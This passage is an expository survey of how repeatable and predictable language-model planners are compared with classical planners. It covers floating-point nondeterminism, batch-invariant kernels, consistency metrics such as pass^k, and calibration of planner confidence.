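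Suppose again that a model working on the three-block task has written "unstack c a", "put-down c" and "pick-up". If the next word has invented logits of 2 for "b" and 1 for "a", the probabilities at temperature 1 are 0.73 and 0.27. The decoding procedure takes a number between 0 and 1 from the random number generator and writes "b" if the number is below 0.73, and "a" otherwise. A draw of 0.41 gives "b" and leads towards the valid six-step plan, while a draw of 0.80 gives "a", so the plan picks up block A instead.

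If the model then stacks A on B and tries to pick up B, the plan is invalid. If it instead puts A down again and builds the tower correctly, the plan is valid and has eight steps. The same prompt can therefore produce a shortest plan, a longer valid plan or an invalid one, depending on a single token and how the model continues after it.

With these probabilities, the chance that ten runs all write the same block name at this point is only about 4%. At temperature 0.5, where "b" has a probability of 0.88, the chance rises to 28%. A long plan contains many such choices. Some are harmless, because two plans that handle unrelated blocks in different orders can both be valid.

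Fixing the seed makes the generator produce the same draws on every run. Hydari and Iqbal describe the output as a function of the model's probabilities and the generator's state, so the same probabilities and state produce the same text. However, the probabilities have to match almost exactly. If the draw is 0.7310, and the probability of "b" is 0.7311 on one run and 0.7309 on another, the two runs produce plans that pick up different blocks despite using the same seed.

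When a model chooses one action at a time in a simulator, a different action in one run also changes the prompts that follow. If the model picks up different blocks in two runs, the simulator returns a different state in each, and the model has to continue from that state.

### Rounding differences at temperature zero

Hosted chat models can give different outputs for the same prompt even at a temperature of zero, as Chattopadhayay and Halder (2026) note in *Belief-State Engine*. Greedy decoding uses no random numbers, so in principle it should give the same text every time, and Valmeekam and colleagues assumed in PlanBench that a temperature of zero made the models deterministic.

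The cause lies in how computers store numbers. A floating-point number keeps a fixed number of significant digits, like a number in scientific notation. With three digits, the sum of 1230 and 23.4 is 1250, because there is no room for the rest of 1253.4. Since every addition can involve rounding, the result can depend on the order of the additions. Thinking Machines Lab's *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, an article from September 2025, gives this example:

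(0.1 + 10²⁰) − 10²⁰ = 0

0.1 + (10²⁰ − 10²⁰) = 0.1

In the first line, 0.1 disappears when the computer adds it to a much larger number. In the second line, the two large numbers cancel first, so 0.1 remains.

A language model calculates its logits by adding up many long lists of products. On a graphics processor (GPU), programs called kernels do this work, each performing one operation, such as a matrix multiplication, on many cores at once. For efficiency, a server processes requests from several users together in a batch. A large batch gives the cores enough work for each to calculate whole sums by itself. A small batch would leave some cores idle, so a kernel may split each sum among several cores and combine their results. One core might calculate ((x₁ + x₂) + x₃) + x₄, while two cores would calculate (x₁ + x₂) + (x₃ + x₄). The two results are equal in ordinary arithmetic but can differ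 slightly after rounding.

The batch size depends on how many other people are using the server at that moment. The server would return the same texts if it received exactly the same set of requests. But a user cannot see or control the other requests, so the output seems to vary for no reason.

Another common explanation, given in *Give Me FP32 or Give Me Death?* (Yuan, Li and colleagues, 2025), is that GPU cores finish in an unpredictable order and add their results as they finish. Thinking Machines Lab argues that this does not happen when a language model generates text, because the usual kernels combine partial results in a fixed order. When the lab repeated one matrix multiplication 1,000 times on a GPU, the results were identical to the last digit. When it multiplied the same row of numbers alone and in a batch of 2,048 rows, the results differed. In its tests, the variation in a model's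 texts also disappeared once the kernels no longer depended on batch size, which would not have happened if the timing of the cores had been responsible.

### From a rounding difference to a different plan

Most rounding differences have no effect on the text because the leading token is far ahead of the others. They matter when two tokens are almost tied. With only two candidates, the probability of the first is

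p = 1 / (1 + exp(−(z₁ − z₂)))

where z₁ and z₂ are the logits. If rounding changes the difference between the logits by a small amount δ, p changes by about p(1 − p)δ. For δ = 0.1, this is 2.5 percentage points when p is 0.5, but only 0.1 points when p is 0.99.

In *Beyond Reproducibility*, Fu, Martínez and colleagues (2026) confirmed this pattern in four open models with 8 to 12 billion parameters. They ran each test prompt 50 times alongside a varying set of other prompts. Token probabilities between about 0.1 and 0.9 varied noticeably, while those near 0 or 1 hardly changed. The size of the effect was similar across four types of processor and across versions of one model ranging from 270 million to 12 billion parameters. Rounding can also reverse the probability ranking of two tokens, which a change of temperature never does.

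In the blocks example, logits of 2 and 1 are far enough apart for greedy decoding to choose "b" on every run. If the logits were 1.50 for "b" and 1.49 for "a", a change of 0.02 in either could reverse their order. The model might then return a valid plan or an invalid one depending on how busy the server is.

After one token differs, the rest of the text builds on a different beginning, and further near-ties can cause more differences. Thinking Machines Lab gave Qwen3-235B, a large open model, the prompt "Tell me about Richard Feynman" 1,000 times at temperature zero. The model produced 80 distinct texts of 1,000 tokens each, and the most common one appeared 78 times. All 1,000 outputs were the same for the first 102 tokens. At the next token, 992 began to give Feynman's birthplace as "Queens, New York" and eight as "New York City", so nearly all the variety came from later tokens.

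A plan leaves less freedom in wording than a description of a physicist, so getting 80 different descriptions from one prompt does not imply getting 80 different plans. A model that writes a six-step plan directly needs only a few dozen tokens, so it has few opportunities to diverge. A reasoning model may write tens of thousands of tokens before it states its plan, and a change anywhere in that text can lead it to a different plan.

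### How much accuracy can change

Yuan and colleagues tested how rounding affects the answers of four small models under greedy decoding. They ran each model in 12 configurations, combining two types of GPU, two or four GPUs, and batches of 8, 16 or 32 requests. One of the tests was AIME'24, a set of 30 competition mathematics problems. They also compared the number formats BF16 and FP16, which use 16 bits per number, and FP32, which uses 32. BF16 uses 7 of its bits for the digits after the leading digit, FP16 uses 10, and FP32 uses 23. The table gives the standard deviation of accuracy across the 12 configurations, in percentage points.

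| Model | Reasoning model? | BF16 | FP16 | FP32 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | Yes | 9.15 | 5.74 | 0 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B | Yes | 4.60 | 6.00 | 0 |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | No | 1.71 | 0 | 0 |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | No | 1.92 | 1.30 | 0 |

One of the paper's examples, the sum of 0.0016, 0.0027 and 1, shows why the number format matters. Just above 1, neighbouring BF16 numbers are about 0.0078 apart. Adding the two small numbers first gives 0.0043, which is more than half of this gap, so the total rounds up to 1.0078. Adding each in turn to 1 gives 1, because each is less than half of the gap and the total rounds back down. In FP32 both orders give the same result.

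The figure of 9.15 points corresponds to fewer than three problems on a test of 30. On MATH500, a much larger set of mathematics problems, the same model's accuracy in BF16 had a standard deviation of only 1.04 points. Even so, the text of more than 90% of the MATH500 answers diverged at some point across the configurations. Average accuracy can therefore stay steady while individual answers change, and those changes matter more to someone who needs one particular plan.

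Yuan and colleagues did not test planning or frontier models, so their percentages may not apply to either. PlanBench treated temperature zero as deterministic, which probably distorted the scores of the early models only slightly. Those models wrote short answers without long reasoning, like the two models in the table that varied by less than two points. The assumption is much riskier for reasoning models. With GPT-5, users cannot choose greedy decoding at all.

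### Making text generation deterministic

One remedy is to make rounding errors smaller. With FP32, only 2.2% of the MATH500 answers from the first model in the table diverged, but according to Yuan and colleagues, FP32 takes twice as much memory and time as BF16. Their compromise, LayerCast, stores the model's weights in 16 bits and converts them to 32 bits just before each calculation. It uses 34% less memory than full FP32, and fewer than 3.4% of the answers diverged. With either method, rounding errors rarely reverse the order of two tokens, including across different hardware, but they still can.

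The other remedy is to fix the order of the additions. Thinking Machines Lab rewrote the kernels for the three operations that involve long sums to make them batch-invariant, meaning that a request gets the same result whatever the batch size. For matrix multiplication, the simplest way is to divide the work the same way for every batch. The attention operation, which relates each token to earlier ones, needs more care because the sums grow with the text. A normal kernel might divide 1,000 entries into four parts of 250, but use a different number of parts when the server is busier. The batch-invariant kernel always uses a fixed part size, such as 256, which gives three full parts and a remainder of 232. With the new kernels, all 1,000 texts about Feynman were identical.

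This remedy also makes the model slower. On one GPU, a server running an eight-billion-parameter model took 26 seconds to generate 1,000 texts of about 100 tokens with its normal kernels. The first deterministic version took 55 seconds, and an improved attention kernel reduced this to 42, about 60% longer than normal. Thinking Machines Lab had put little effort into optimising its kernels, so a smaller slowdown may be possible. The developers of SGLang, a widely used program for serving language models, soon built on the same kernels to offer a deterministic mode, described in LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* (2025).

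Choosing a favourable batch size is not a dependable alternative. Yuan and colleagues found that token probabilities varied more with small batches, while Fu and colleagues found that they varied more with large ones.

Batch-invariant kernels guarantee identical results only on the same hardware and software, because a different type of GPU or a new software version may round differently. If the temperature is above zero, the user also has to fix the seed. Most importantly, these remedies are available to people who run a model themselves, while users of a hosted model have to rely on the provider to adopt them.

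### Changes behind the interface

A provider can change more than the batch size while the user's prompt stays the same. Hydari and Iqbal list the model version, the number format, and how the service routes requests to its computers. Setting a seed usually cannot remove the resulting differences. If the provider replaces the model between Monday and Friday, even a deterministic server can return a different plan for the same prompt on Friday.

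Systems that build the prompt automatically add another source of variation. An assistant that plans deliveries might retrieve company rules, earlier conversations and current database contents before it calls the model, so the text the model receives can differ even when the user types the same request. Hydari and Iqbal recommend saving the complete prompt and what each tool returned, so that a later run can start from the same information. Repeating a plan exactly also requires the same model, software, hardware and decoding settings. Rewording a prompt can change the plan too, but that concerns predictability rather than determinism, because the input has changed.

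### Determinism in Fast Downward

Classical planners also have to choose between options that look equally good. In the three-block task, once C is on the table, the state with A in the hand and the state with B in the hand both have an estimate of 3. This estimate is a count of actions, so the tie is exact, and rounding differences caused by the computer's load cannot break it.

According to *OpenList*, part of the documentation for Scorpion, which extends Fast Downward, the ordinary best-first queue breaks ties by a fixed first-in, first-out rule. When two states have equal estimates, the search first explores the one it found earlier. The state with B in the hand therefore comes before the state with A on B, which has the same estimate but joined the queue later. As long as the planner generates states in the same order, the search takes the same course on every run.

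Users can add randomness on purpose. One type of queue normally returns the state with the lowest estimate, but with a chosen probability ε it picks any state in the queue at random. Another groups states with equal estimates, then picks a random group and a random state from it. This can help when the heuristic is misleading and the search would otherwise spend all its time on unpromising states. Both queues let users set the seed to make the random choices repeat. The developers try to limit this option to components that need it. *Use RNG class in VariableOrderFinder* (silvan, 2021) changed the code so that a component that made no random choices would not gain a seed option.

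Fast Downward's output has also varied by accident. In 2013 a developer reported on the planner's issue tracker that ten runs of the translator on the same task had produced one output eight times and a different output twice. The translator, written in Python, went through some collections in an order that could change between runs. It could therefore find different groups of mutually exclusive facts and so give the search a different set of variables. The developers fixed the order by sorting the items, but in one domain the sorted order often raised translation times from about 40 seconds to 300 or more. They moved the remaining work to a separate issue.

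Time limits are a more lasting cause of variation. LAMA keeps looking for shorter plans until its time is up, so its final plan depends on how far it gets. Suppose the limit is 180 seconds and LAMA finds a 65-action plan after 170 seconds on one computer. On a computer where the same search takes 10% longer, it would need 187 seconds to find that plan, so it would return an earlier, longer one. Limiting the number of explored states instead would avoid this problem, because the search explores the same states in the same order on both computers.

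The speed of the computer can also change the plan that a portfolio returns, because a portfolio runs several search methods in turn with a time limit for each. Trappmann (2021), in *Newbe question about searches*, describes running one such portfolio, Fast Downward Stone Soup, for up to ten hours on a puzzle with known solutions of fewer than 80 steps. The best plan it found had 112 steps, and some of the searches had run out of time. On a faster computer, those searches would have got further and might have found a better plan.

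A different seed, variable order or time limit can change which plan Fast Downward returns, how long the plan is, and whether the planner finds one at all. The search is still sound, so every plan it returns is valid for the given action model. A language model, by contrast, can return a valid plan on one run and an invalid plan on another run of the same prompt.

### Repeating the same wrong plan

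A deterministic planner can be wrong every time, so agreement between its runs is not evidence that the plan works. If the logits for "a" and "b" were reversed and the model followed the tempting plan, a thousand greedy runs with batch-invariant kernels would all give the same invalid plan.

Variation can be useful if a program checks the plans. With the reversed logits, sampling at temperature 1 still produces "b" 27% of the time, so five attempts have a 79% chance of including at least one that picks up B at this point. Repeating a deterministic run with the same prompt would only produce the same plan again.

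A classical planner can also repeat a mistake if its action model is wrong. Suppose someone writing the PDDL for the blocks world forgets the precondition `(clear ?b)` in the pick-up action. The hand can then pick up a block from the table even if another block is on top of it. An optimal planner now solves the three-block task in only four actions, for example pick up B, stack B on C, pick up A, stack A on B. C stays on A throughout, so the final state has A on B, B on C and C on A, which is impossible with real blocks. With fixed tie-breaking, the planner returns the same four actions on every run, and a validator that uses the same faulty PDDL accepts them.

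## Consistency: how much plans vary from run to run

Consistency is the degree to which a planner's results match from run to run, whereas determinism requires them to match exactly. Researchers measure consistency by giving a planner the same task several times and comparing the results. The outcome varies if some runs produce a valid plan and others an invalid one. The path varies if the runs produce different lists of actions, even if all of them are valid. If a model solves the three-block task with the six-step plan on one run and the eight-step plan on another, its path varies but its outcome doesn't, so someone who only needs the tower can ignore the difference.

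### Counting successes over repeated runs

Let p be the probability that a single run on a given task succeeds. If the runs are independent, the chance that at least one of k runs succeeds is

pass@k = 1 − (1 − p)ᵏ

and the chance that all k runs succeed is

pass^k = pᵏ

If a planner succeeds on 90% of runs (p = 0.9), at least one of five runs almost always succeeds (pass@5 = 0.99999), but all five succeed only 59% of the time (pass^5 = 0.9⁵ = 0.59). Five successes in a row are therefore weak evidence of reliability. To be 95% confident that a planner fails a task less than one time in ten, a tester needs 29 successes in a row.

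Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, use a measure called outcome consistency. It is the mean over all tasks of

(2p − 1)²

A task's consistency score is (2p − 1)², where p is the fraction of its runs that succeed. The score is 1 if the runs always succeed or always fail, 0.64 if 90% succeed, and 0 if half succeed. The formula divides the variance of a yes-or-no result, p(1 − p), by its maximum of 0.25, which occurs at p = 0.5, and subtracts the result from 1.

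Two planners with the same average success rate can score very differently. Suppose that one solves the same six of ten tasks on every run, while the other has a 60% chance of solving each task:

| Measure | Same six tasks every time | 60% chance on every task |
|---|---|---|
| Average success rate | 60% | 60% |
| pass@5 | 60% | 99% |
| pass^5 | 60% | 8% |
| Outcome consistency | 1 | 0.04 |

The first column resembles a classical planner with fixed settings, which gets the same result on a task each time unless the search finishes close to its time limit. Its user can learn which tasks it fails and handle those another way. The planner in the second column is worse if people carry out its plans unchecked, but better if a validator checks up to five attempts, because it then solves nearly every task.

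High outcome consistency does not always mean that a planner is good, because one that never succeeds also scores 1. An average success rate near 0 or 1 also raises the minimum possible score. If the average success rate is a, outcome consistency is at least (2a − 1)², so a planner that solves 13% of tasks scores at least 0.55 however erratic it is. Estimating p from a few runs also biases the score upward. A task with p = 0.5 should score 0, but over five runs it scores 0.2 on average, because five runs cannot split evenly and sometimes all agree by chance.

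### Comparing the actions of two runs

Rabanser and colleagues measure path consistency in two ways. The first compares how often each type of action occurs in two runs, ignoring order. It uses the Jensen–Shannon divergence, which ranges from 0 if the proportions are identical to 1 if the runs have no action type in common. The second divides the edit distance between the two lists of actions (the smallest number of insertions, deletions and substitutions that turns one into the other) by the length of the longer list. Each consistency score is 1 minus the average divergence or normalized distance over all pairs of runs.

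Suppose a truck has to deliver two parcels, and one run produces the plan "load parcel 1, load parcel 2, drive, unload parcel 1, unload parcel 2". Another run produces the same plan with the first two actions swapped. Both plans work because the two loading actions are independent. They contain each action equally often, so their action frequencies score 1. Turning one plan into the other takes two substitutions, and each plan has five actions, so their order scores 1 − 2/5 = 0.6.

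The table adds three more pairs of plans. The second pair is for a problem with four blocks on a table, where the goal is to put block A on block B and block C on block D. The comparison of frequencies uses only the type of action, such as "load", while the comparison of order uses the whole action, such as "load parcel 1".

| Two runs compared | Action frequencies | Action order | Both valid? |
|---|---|---|---|
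| Truck, parcels loaded in opposite orders | 1 | 0.60 | Yes |
| Four blocks, towers built in opposite orders | 1 | 0 | Yes |
| Three blocks, six-step plan and eight-step plan | 0.99 | 0.75 | Yes |
| Three blocks, six-step plan and tempting plan | 1 | 0.33 | No |

The tempting but invalid plan has the same six actions as the valid one, so the action frequencies are the same for both. The order score reflects the difference, but it is even lower for the two pairs of towers, where the change is harmless. Neither score shows whether a difference between two plans matters, so path consistency has to be read together with validity.

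### Repeated runs of AI agents

Rabanser and colleagues applied these measures to 15 models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, released between early 2024 and mid-2026. The models worked as agents, choosing an action, seeing its result and then choosing the next. One test was GAIA, a set of 165 questions that require browsing the web, reading files and reasoning in several steps. The other was τ-bench, in which an agent handles requests from simulated airline customers. The researchers used only 26 of its 50 tasks, because an earlier study had found errors in the rest. Each model attempted each task five times. The temperature was zero for every model that lets users set it, so the variation in those models came from sources such as rounding, not random sampling.

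The GAIA and τ-bench results are evidence about how consistently models choose sequences of actions, but only indirect evidence about plans for formal tasks. Neither benchmark uses PDDL tasks, and the agents do not write a complete plan in advance. An agent succeeds in GAIA by giving the right answer, and in τ-bench by leaving the airline's database in the right state. Web pages can also change between runs of GAIA, so not all of the variation comes from the model.

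Outcome consistency was low for all the models and had improved little over two years of new releases. Princeton's *Benchmark* page for GAIA, part of the study's online dashboard, gives scores between 0.58 and 0.84. GPT-5.5 scored 0.60, and Princeton's *Agent* page lists its average success rate as 62.8%. With five runs per task, the only possible scores for a task are 1, 0.36 and 0.04, so an average of 0.60 means that GPT-5.5 succeeded in some runs and failed in others on at least two fifths of the questions. It was more consistent on the more structured airline tasks, with a success rate of 79.5% and an outcome consistency of 0.83, according to Princeton's *GPT-5.5 on τ-bench (airline, clean)*.

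The agents varied more in the order of their actions than in the types of action they chose. On GAIA, their consistency scores ranged from 0.71 to 0.90 for action frequencies and from 0.53 to 0.79 for order, and every agent scored lower on order. Rabanser and colleagues call this pattern "what but not when" and interpret it as a weakness in planning. Part of the gap may come from the measures. The eight-step plan in the table above contains the six-step plan in the same order, plus two extra actions, yet the pair scores 0.99 for frequencies and 0.75 for order.

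Smaller models were often as consistent as larger ones, or more so. The researchers suggest that larger models can solve a task in more ways, so their runs vary more. GPT-5.5 fits this explanation, with the lowest consistency scores of all 15 agents on GAIA for both action frequencies and action order. But some weak models are consistent mainly because they keep failing. Claude 3 Haiku, a small model from 2024, has a success rate of 20.5% and an outcome consistency of 0.76 in Princeton's *Claude 3 Haiku on τ-bench (airline, clean)*. It was nearly as consistent as GPT-5.5, which succeeded about as often as Claude 3 Haiku failed. On GAIA, an agent that solved only 12.9% of the tasks had an outcome consistency of 0.84, equal to the best agents.

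The arguments of an action can also vary from run to run. *Harness Engineering for Predictable Agentic Systems* (Dhage, 2026) cites Yagubyan's measurements of six models on 19 tasks. Across runs, the similarity of tool order averaged about 0.87, but the agreement of the tools' arguments averaged only about 0.69. A wrong argument, such as the wrong block, can invalidate a plan. For the tool-using agents, however, Yagubyan found that consistent tool order predicted success but consistent arguments did not.

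### How evenly the failures are spread

A 90% success rate can mean that every task fails one time in ten, or that one task in ten always fails. Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues (2026), in *Humanity's First Exam*, tested this on 544 questions that are easy for people, such as how many coffee mugs in a picture have no steam rising from them. They ran 18 models six times on each question with the providers' default settings. They estimated pass^4, the chance that four runs are all correct, as the share of all possible groups of four runs that contain no mistake. If five of the six answers are right, 5 of the 15 groups contain no mistake, so pass^4 is 1/3, while pass@4, the chance that at least one of four runs is correct, is 1.

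The questions come in families of four similar versions, so the strictest measure requires 16 correct answers, four for each version. The table gives percentages for three of the models.

| Model | One try | At least one of four | All four | All 16 in a family |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 97.8 | 97.9 | 97.5 | 92.4 |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 93.4 | 95.3 | 91.5 | 73.7 |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite | 68.7 | 83.6 | 52.6 | 18.6 |

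The first three scores of GPT-6.2 Astra are almost equal, so it nearly always gets a given question right or nearly always gets it wrong. If its errors had been spread evenly over the questions, it would have answered only 91.5% correctly four times in a row. Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite was much less consistent, scoring 31 points higher for succeeding at least once than for succeeding every time. Across all 18 models, about half of the shortfall on the strictest measure came from questions a model failed in all six runs, and the rest came from questions it answered correctly only sometimes.

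These results show that the best current models can be very consistent on short questions, but not that they are as consistent when planning. GPT-6.2 Astra wrote only about 200 reasoning tokens per question, while a plan can take tens of thousands.

Agents also fail inconsistently on longer tasks. *Contain, Conform, Compare (Extended Version)* (2026) reports eight runs of a small coding agent on each of 128 tasks. The agent never solved 83 of the tasks, always solved 10, and sometimes solved the other 35, more than a quarter of the set. Its total hardly changed between two sessions of 512 runs each (103 successes and 97), so a stable total does not show that results on individual tasks are stable.

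Corrêa and colleagues made only one attempt per task when they compared frontier models with classical planners, so the models' totals might differ if the test were repeated. If Gemini 3.1 Pro had the same chance of success on every task, its total would vary between runs with a standard deviation of about nine tasks. If its failures were as concentrated in particular tasks as the coding agent's, the standard deviation would be about five. Its lead of 11 tasks over Scorpion Maidu is roughly one to two standard deviations, and a second run could plausibly have erased it.

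### Repeated runs of a robot planner

In *Constrained Natural Language Action Planning for Resilient Embodied Systems*, Byrd, Rivera and colleagues (2025) ran each of ten randomly chosen tasks ten times in ALFWorld, a text simulation of household tasks such as putting a bowl in the microwave. The simplest planner was a language model that chose one action at a time. A second version checked whether each proposed action was applicable according to a PDDL domain. If it was not, a symbolic planner tried to find actions that would make it applicable.

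In the full system, SCLPlan, the language model also writes the goal in PDDL, and the symbolic planner searches for a complete plan. If the search finds none, the language model proposes the next action, and the system checks it as in the second version. The table shows the average success rate, followed by the standard deviation over each task's ten runs, averaged over the tasks. The deviation would be 0.5 if every task succeeded in exactly half of its runs.

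| Language model | Model alone | With precondition check | Full SCLPlan |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3B | 0.03 ± 0.05 | 0.15 ± 0.16 | 0.32 ± 0.32 |
| Llama 8B | 0.07 ± 0.09 | 0.32 ± 0.22 | 0.77 ± 0.39 |
| Llama 70B | 0.36 ± 0.24 | 0.71 ± 0.19 | 0.89 ± 0.13 |
| GPT-4o mini | 0.43 ± 0.39 | 0.78 ± 0.23 | 1.00 ± 0.00 |
| GPT-4o | 0.60 ± 0.31 | 0.94 ± 0.10 | 1.00 ± 0.00 |

With either GPT model, SCLPlan succeeded on all 100 runs. The two smallest Llama models became less repeatable as they improved, because they had previously failed almost every time. Llama 8B's deviation of 0.39 is close to 0.42, the maximum for a success rate of 0.77, so its failures must have been spread over most of the tasks.

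SCLPlan had a perfect score on the ten repeated tasks, but in a separate test on all 134 ALFWorld tasks, it succeeded on 98.5% with GPT-4o and 99.3% with GPT-4o mini. On the repeated tasks, SCLPlan with GPT-4o needed 11.1 steps on average, compared with 24.5 for GPT-4o alone. Although it always succeeded, the number of steps varied between runs of the same task, with a standard deviation of 4.5, probably because the language model still had to decide where to look for objects that the robot had not yet found.

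Byrd and colleagues tested older models, and a current model would probably do better on its own. The experiment is still useful because it compares the same language models with and without a symbolic planner.

### Restricting the plan to a fixed form

Dhage tried to make an agent's runs identical by restricting what the agent can do. Dhage tested two open models, Qwen-2.5-7B and Gemma-3-27B, on calculating expected losses for 12 loans and classifying ten contract clauses. Both tasks have four steps: load the data, validate it, process it and write a report. Dhage measured the reproducibility rate, which is the share of 100 runs whose complete record exactly matches the most common one.

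The first harness, or set of restrictions, fixed the order of the steps, allowed one tool per step, and checked each tool's output. The second version also required the model to write its plan as a list of steps and tools in a fixed format, and rejected any plan that did not match the prescribed sequence.

| Task and model | No harness | Harness | Harness with fixed plan format |
|---|---|---|---|
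| Loans, Qwen | 0.91 | 0.93 | 0.980 |
| Contract, Qwen | 0.79 | 0.68 | 1.000 |
| Loans, Gemma | 0.42 | 0.55 | 1.000 |
| Contract, Gemma | 0.56 | 0.38 | 1.000 |

The first harness made two of the four results worse. Dhage examined each part of the records separately and found that the tools, steps and outputs were already nearly identical across successful runs. Most of the remaining differences were in the plan's wording, which the model could still choose freely. One run might call a step "load_document" and another "Load Document", and the measure counted them as different.

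The rise from 0.42 to 1.000 is less impressive than it looks. With the fixed format, the system records a standard version of the accepted plan instead of the model's own text, which removes any differences in wording. Only one sequence of steps is acceptable, so the model has no real planning to do. The agents also already completed at least 97% of runs correctly before the fixed format was added. The one result below 1.000 comes from two runs in which Qwen failed to call a tool, which a plan format cannot prevent.

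The restrictions had mixed effects on speed. Both models used 15 to 17% fewer tokens with the final version of the harness than with no harness. Qwen finished 14 to 25% faster, but Gemma took 41 to 47% longer, perhaps because it needed more attempts to write an acceptable plan.

The experiment shows why plans need a common notation before anyone compares them. PDDL largely provides one, since a plan is a list of action names and objects from the task. Two runs that both contain `(pick-up b)` share that action, even if the model explains it differently in each.

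### When variety is harmless or useful

Many tasks have a large number of equally good plans. If a truck has to load ten parcels and the order doesn't matter, it can load them in 3,628,800 different orders. A model that picks a different order each time scores poorly on edit distance, even though every parcel still arrives. The three-block task has only one shortest plan, so any other plan is longer or invalid.

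Even variation among valid plans can cause practical problems. Byrd and colleagues point out that unpredictable plan lengths make it harder to schedule a robot's charging or coordinate it with other robots and people. Rabanser and colleagues note that changes in the order of a coding agent's actions make its work harder to review and undo. An organisation that has approved one procedure may need to approve each new one.

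Variety is most useful when a validator can reject bad plans and the planner can try again. In that case pass@k is the relevant measure, but pass^k matters more when every plan is used without validation.

Different valid plans can also give people a choice. A delivery company might prefer a slightly longer route that avoids a busy road, even if nobody included that preference in the formal goal. Some classical planners are designed to produce several valid plans for the same task. Rabanser and colleagues add that an agent that explores several paths may cope better with unexpected obstacles, and advise leaving path consistency out of the overall score where such flexibility is valuable.

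## Predictability: whether success and failure can be foreseen

Predictability is how well a user can foresee whether a planner will succeed on a task before anyone carries out the plan. Even a perfectly consistent planner can be unpredictable, because its user may not know which tasks it solves.

A user can use several kinds of evidence to predict whether a planner will succeed. Success on a similar task is useful evidence only if small changes to the input don't change the result. The size or type of the task helps if it reflects how difficult the task is for this planner. The planner's own confidence helps if it is higher for plans that work than for plans that fail.

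### Rewording a request

Rabanser and colleagues tested how rewording tasks affected their agents' success. They had GPT-4o write five paraphrases of each task, with typos, abbreviations and sentence fragments like those of real users. They divided the success rate on the paraphrases by the success rate on the original tasks, and capped the result at 1. An agent that solves 80% of the original tasks and 68% of the paraphrased ones scores 0.85.

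When requests were reworded, most of the strongest models lost little performance on the airline tasks. Several models lost much more on the open-ended GAIA questions, although the newest ones generally did somewhat better. The researchers suggest that a reworded airline request still leads to one of a few valid sequences of tool calls, whereas an agent that reads an open question slightly differently may start a different web search, and all its later steps build on that search. Most agents coped better with simulated technical faults, such as time-outs, than with rewording.

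The score compares averages, so it can miss changes on individual tasks that people who plan with a language model notice. In *SHRIMP*, Schroder, Cheng and colleagues (2026) asked 35 people to plan kitchen tasks, such as setting a table, for a pair of robot arms. GPT 5.1 turned each typed request into a list of robot actions, which participants could simulate before running it on the real robot. Six participants reported that similar prompts produced different plans. Sometimes the model ordered the actions differently, which left an arm in a position from which it could not reach its next target. The participants did not know this was the cause. One succeeded in the first trial, failed in the other two with what seemed to be the same prompts, and could not explain why.

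The researchers attribute the differences to the model's non-determinism, but the study was not designed to separate random variation from the effect of small changes in wording. Six people brought the problem up, but others may have met it without mentioning it.

Each participant used three versions of the system. One hid the plan, one showed its main steps, and one let people inspect and edit every step. People rated the third version as more transparent than the first (4.77 against 4.34 on average) and felt more in control. Their task success did not differ significantly between the versions.

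### Calibration and discrimination

A planner is well calibrated if its stated confidence matches its success rate, so that 80% of the plans with a confidence of 80% are valid. The usual measure of calibration error puts plans with similar confidence into groups and computes

Σ_b (n_b / N) · |share valid in group b − average confidence in group b|

where n_b is the number of plans in group b and N is the total number of plans. An error of 0 is perfect.

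Discrimination is the probability that a randomly chosen valid plan has higher confidence than a randomly chosen invalid one, with ties counting as half. A score of 1 is perfect, and 0.5 is no better than chance.

Suppose three planners each write 100 plans, of which 60 are valid. Planner A gives every plan a confidence of 60%. Planner B gives 90% to 50 plans, of which 45 are valid, and 30% to the other 50, of which 15 are valid. Planner C gives 95% to all its valid plans and 90% to all its invalid ones. The Brier score in the last column is the average squared difference between the confidence and the result, counting a valid plan as 1 and an invalid plan as 0. A lower score is better.

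| Planner | Calibration error | Discrimination | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0 | 0.50 | 0.24 |
| B | 0 | 0.81 | 0.15 |
| C | 0.39 | 1.00 | 0.33 |

Planner A is perfectly calibrated, but its confidence does not help users tell its good plans from its bad ones. A user who picks 50 of its plans to carry out should expect 20 failures. With planner B, the user can pick the 50 plans with high confidence and have only five failures. Planner C is badly overconfident, but a user who has seen enough of its results could accept only plans with confidence above 92% and avoid every failure.

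Rabanser and colleagues asked each agent to rate its confidence from 0 to 100 after it finished a task. Calibration has improved noticeably in recent models, especially Anthropic's Claude models. Claude Opus 4.7 was consistently underconfident on GAIA, but the agents were still overconfident on the airline tasks. Errors in a test's answer key can make agents look more overconfident than they are, because correct solutions are marked wrong. Calibration improved when the researchers left out the airline tasks with known errors.

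Progress on discrimination has been less even. On GAIA, most models' confidence was modestly informative, but it had not noticeably improved, and some of the newest models did worse than earlier ones. On the airline tasks, discrimination has generally improved, but from a low level. For most models, keeping only the highest-confidence answers was no better than keeping a random selection, and only Claude Opus 4.5 and 4.7 did modestly better. These estimates are rough because a model that solves most of 26 tasks has few failures to compare with its successes.

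An agent that rates itself after a task has already seen error messages and the effects of its actions. A model that writes a complete plan in advance has no such feedback, so its confidence could be less informative than these findings suggest.

Confidence in each step is also a poor guide to the whole plan. Lin, Lan and colleagues (2026), in *Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Agents*, show that a model can be well calibrated at every step without being well calibrated for complete runs. Suppose a model writes ten-step plans, is 90% confident in each step, and gets 90% of its steps right. If its mistakes are independent, only about 35% of its plans contain no mistake (0.9¹⁰), but if they all fall in one plan out of ten, 90% of its plans contain no mistake.

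Lin and colleagues also tested four models on runs of up to 50 steps. The agents' stated confidence did not consistently predict success better than a baseline that used only the step number. Averaging over whole runs hid some overconfidence that appeared only in later steps.

### Deciding when a robot should ask for help

Conformal prediction is a statistical method that turns a model's scores into a set of options that contains the correct one with a chosen probability. *Robots That Ask For Help* (Ren, Dixit and colleagues, 2023) was the first paper to use it for planning with language models. In its system, KnowNo, a robot acts if the set contains one option and asks a person if it contains several.

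In one example, someone tells a robot to put the bowl in the microwave, but there is a plastic bowl and a metal one. The language model writes four possible next actions, and the system adds a fifth option, "an option not listed here". The model then answers a multiple-choice question about which option is right, and its probabilities for the five answer letters serve as scores.

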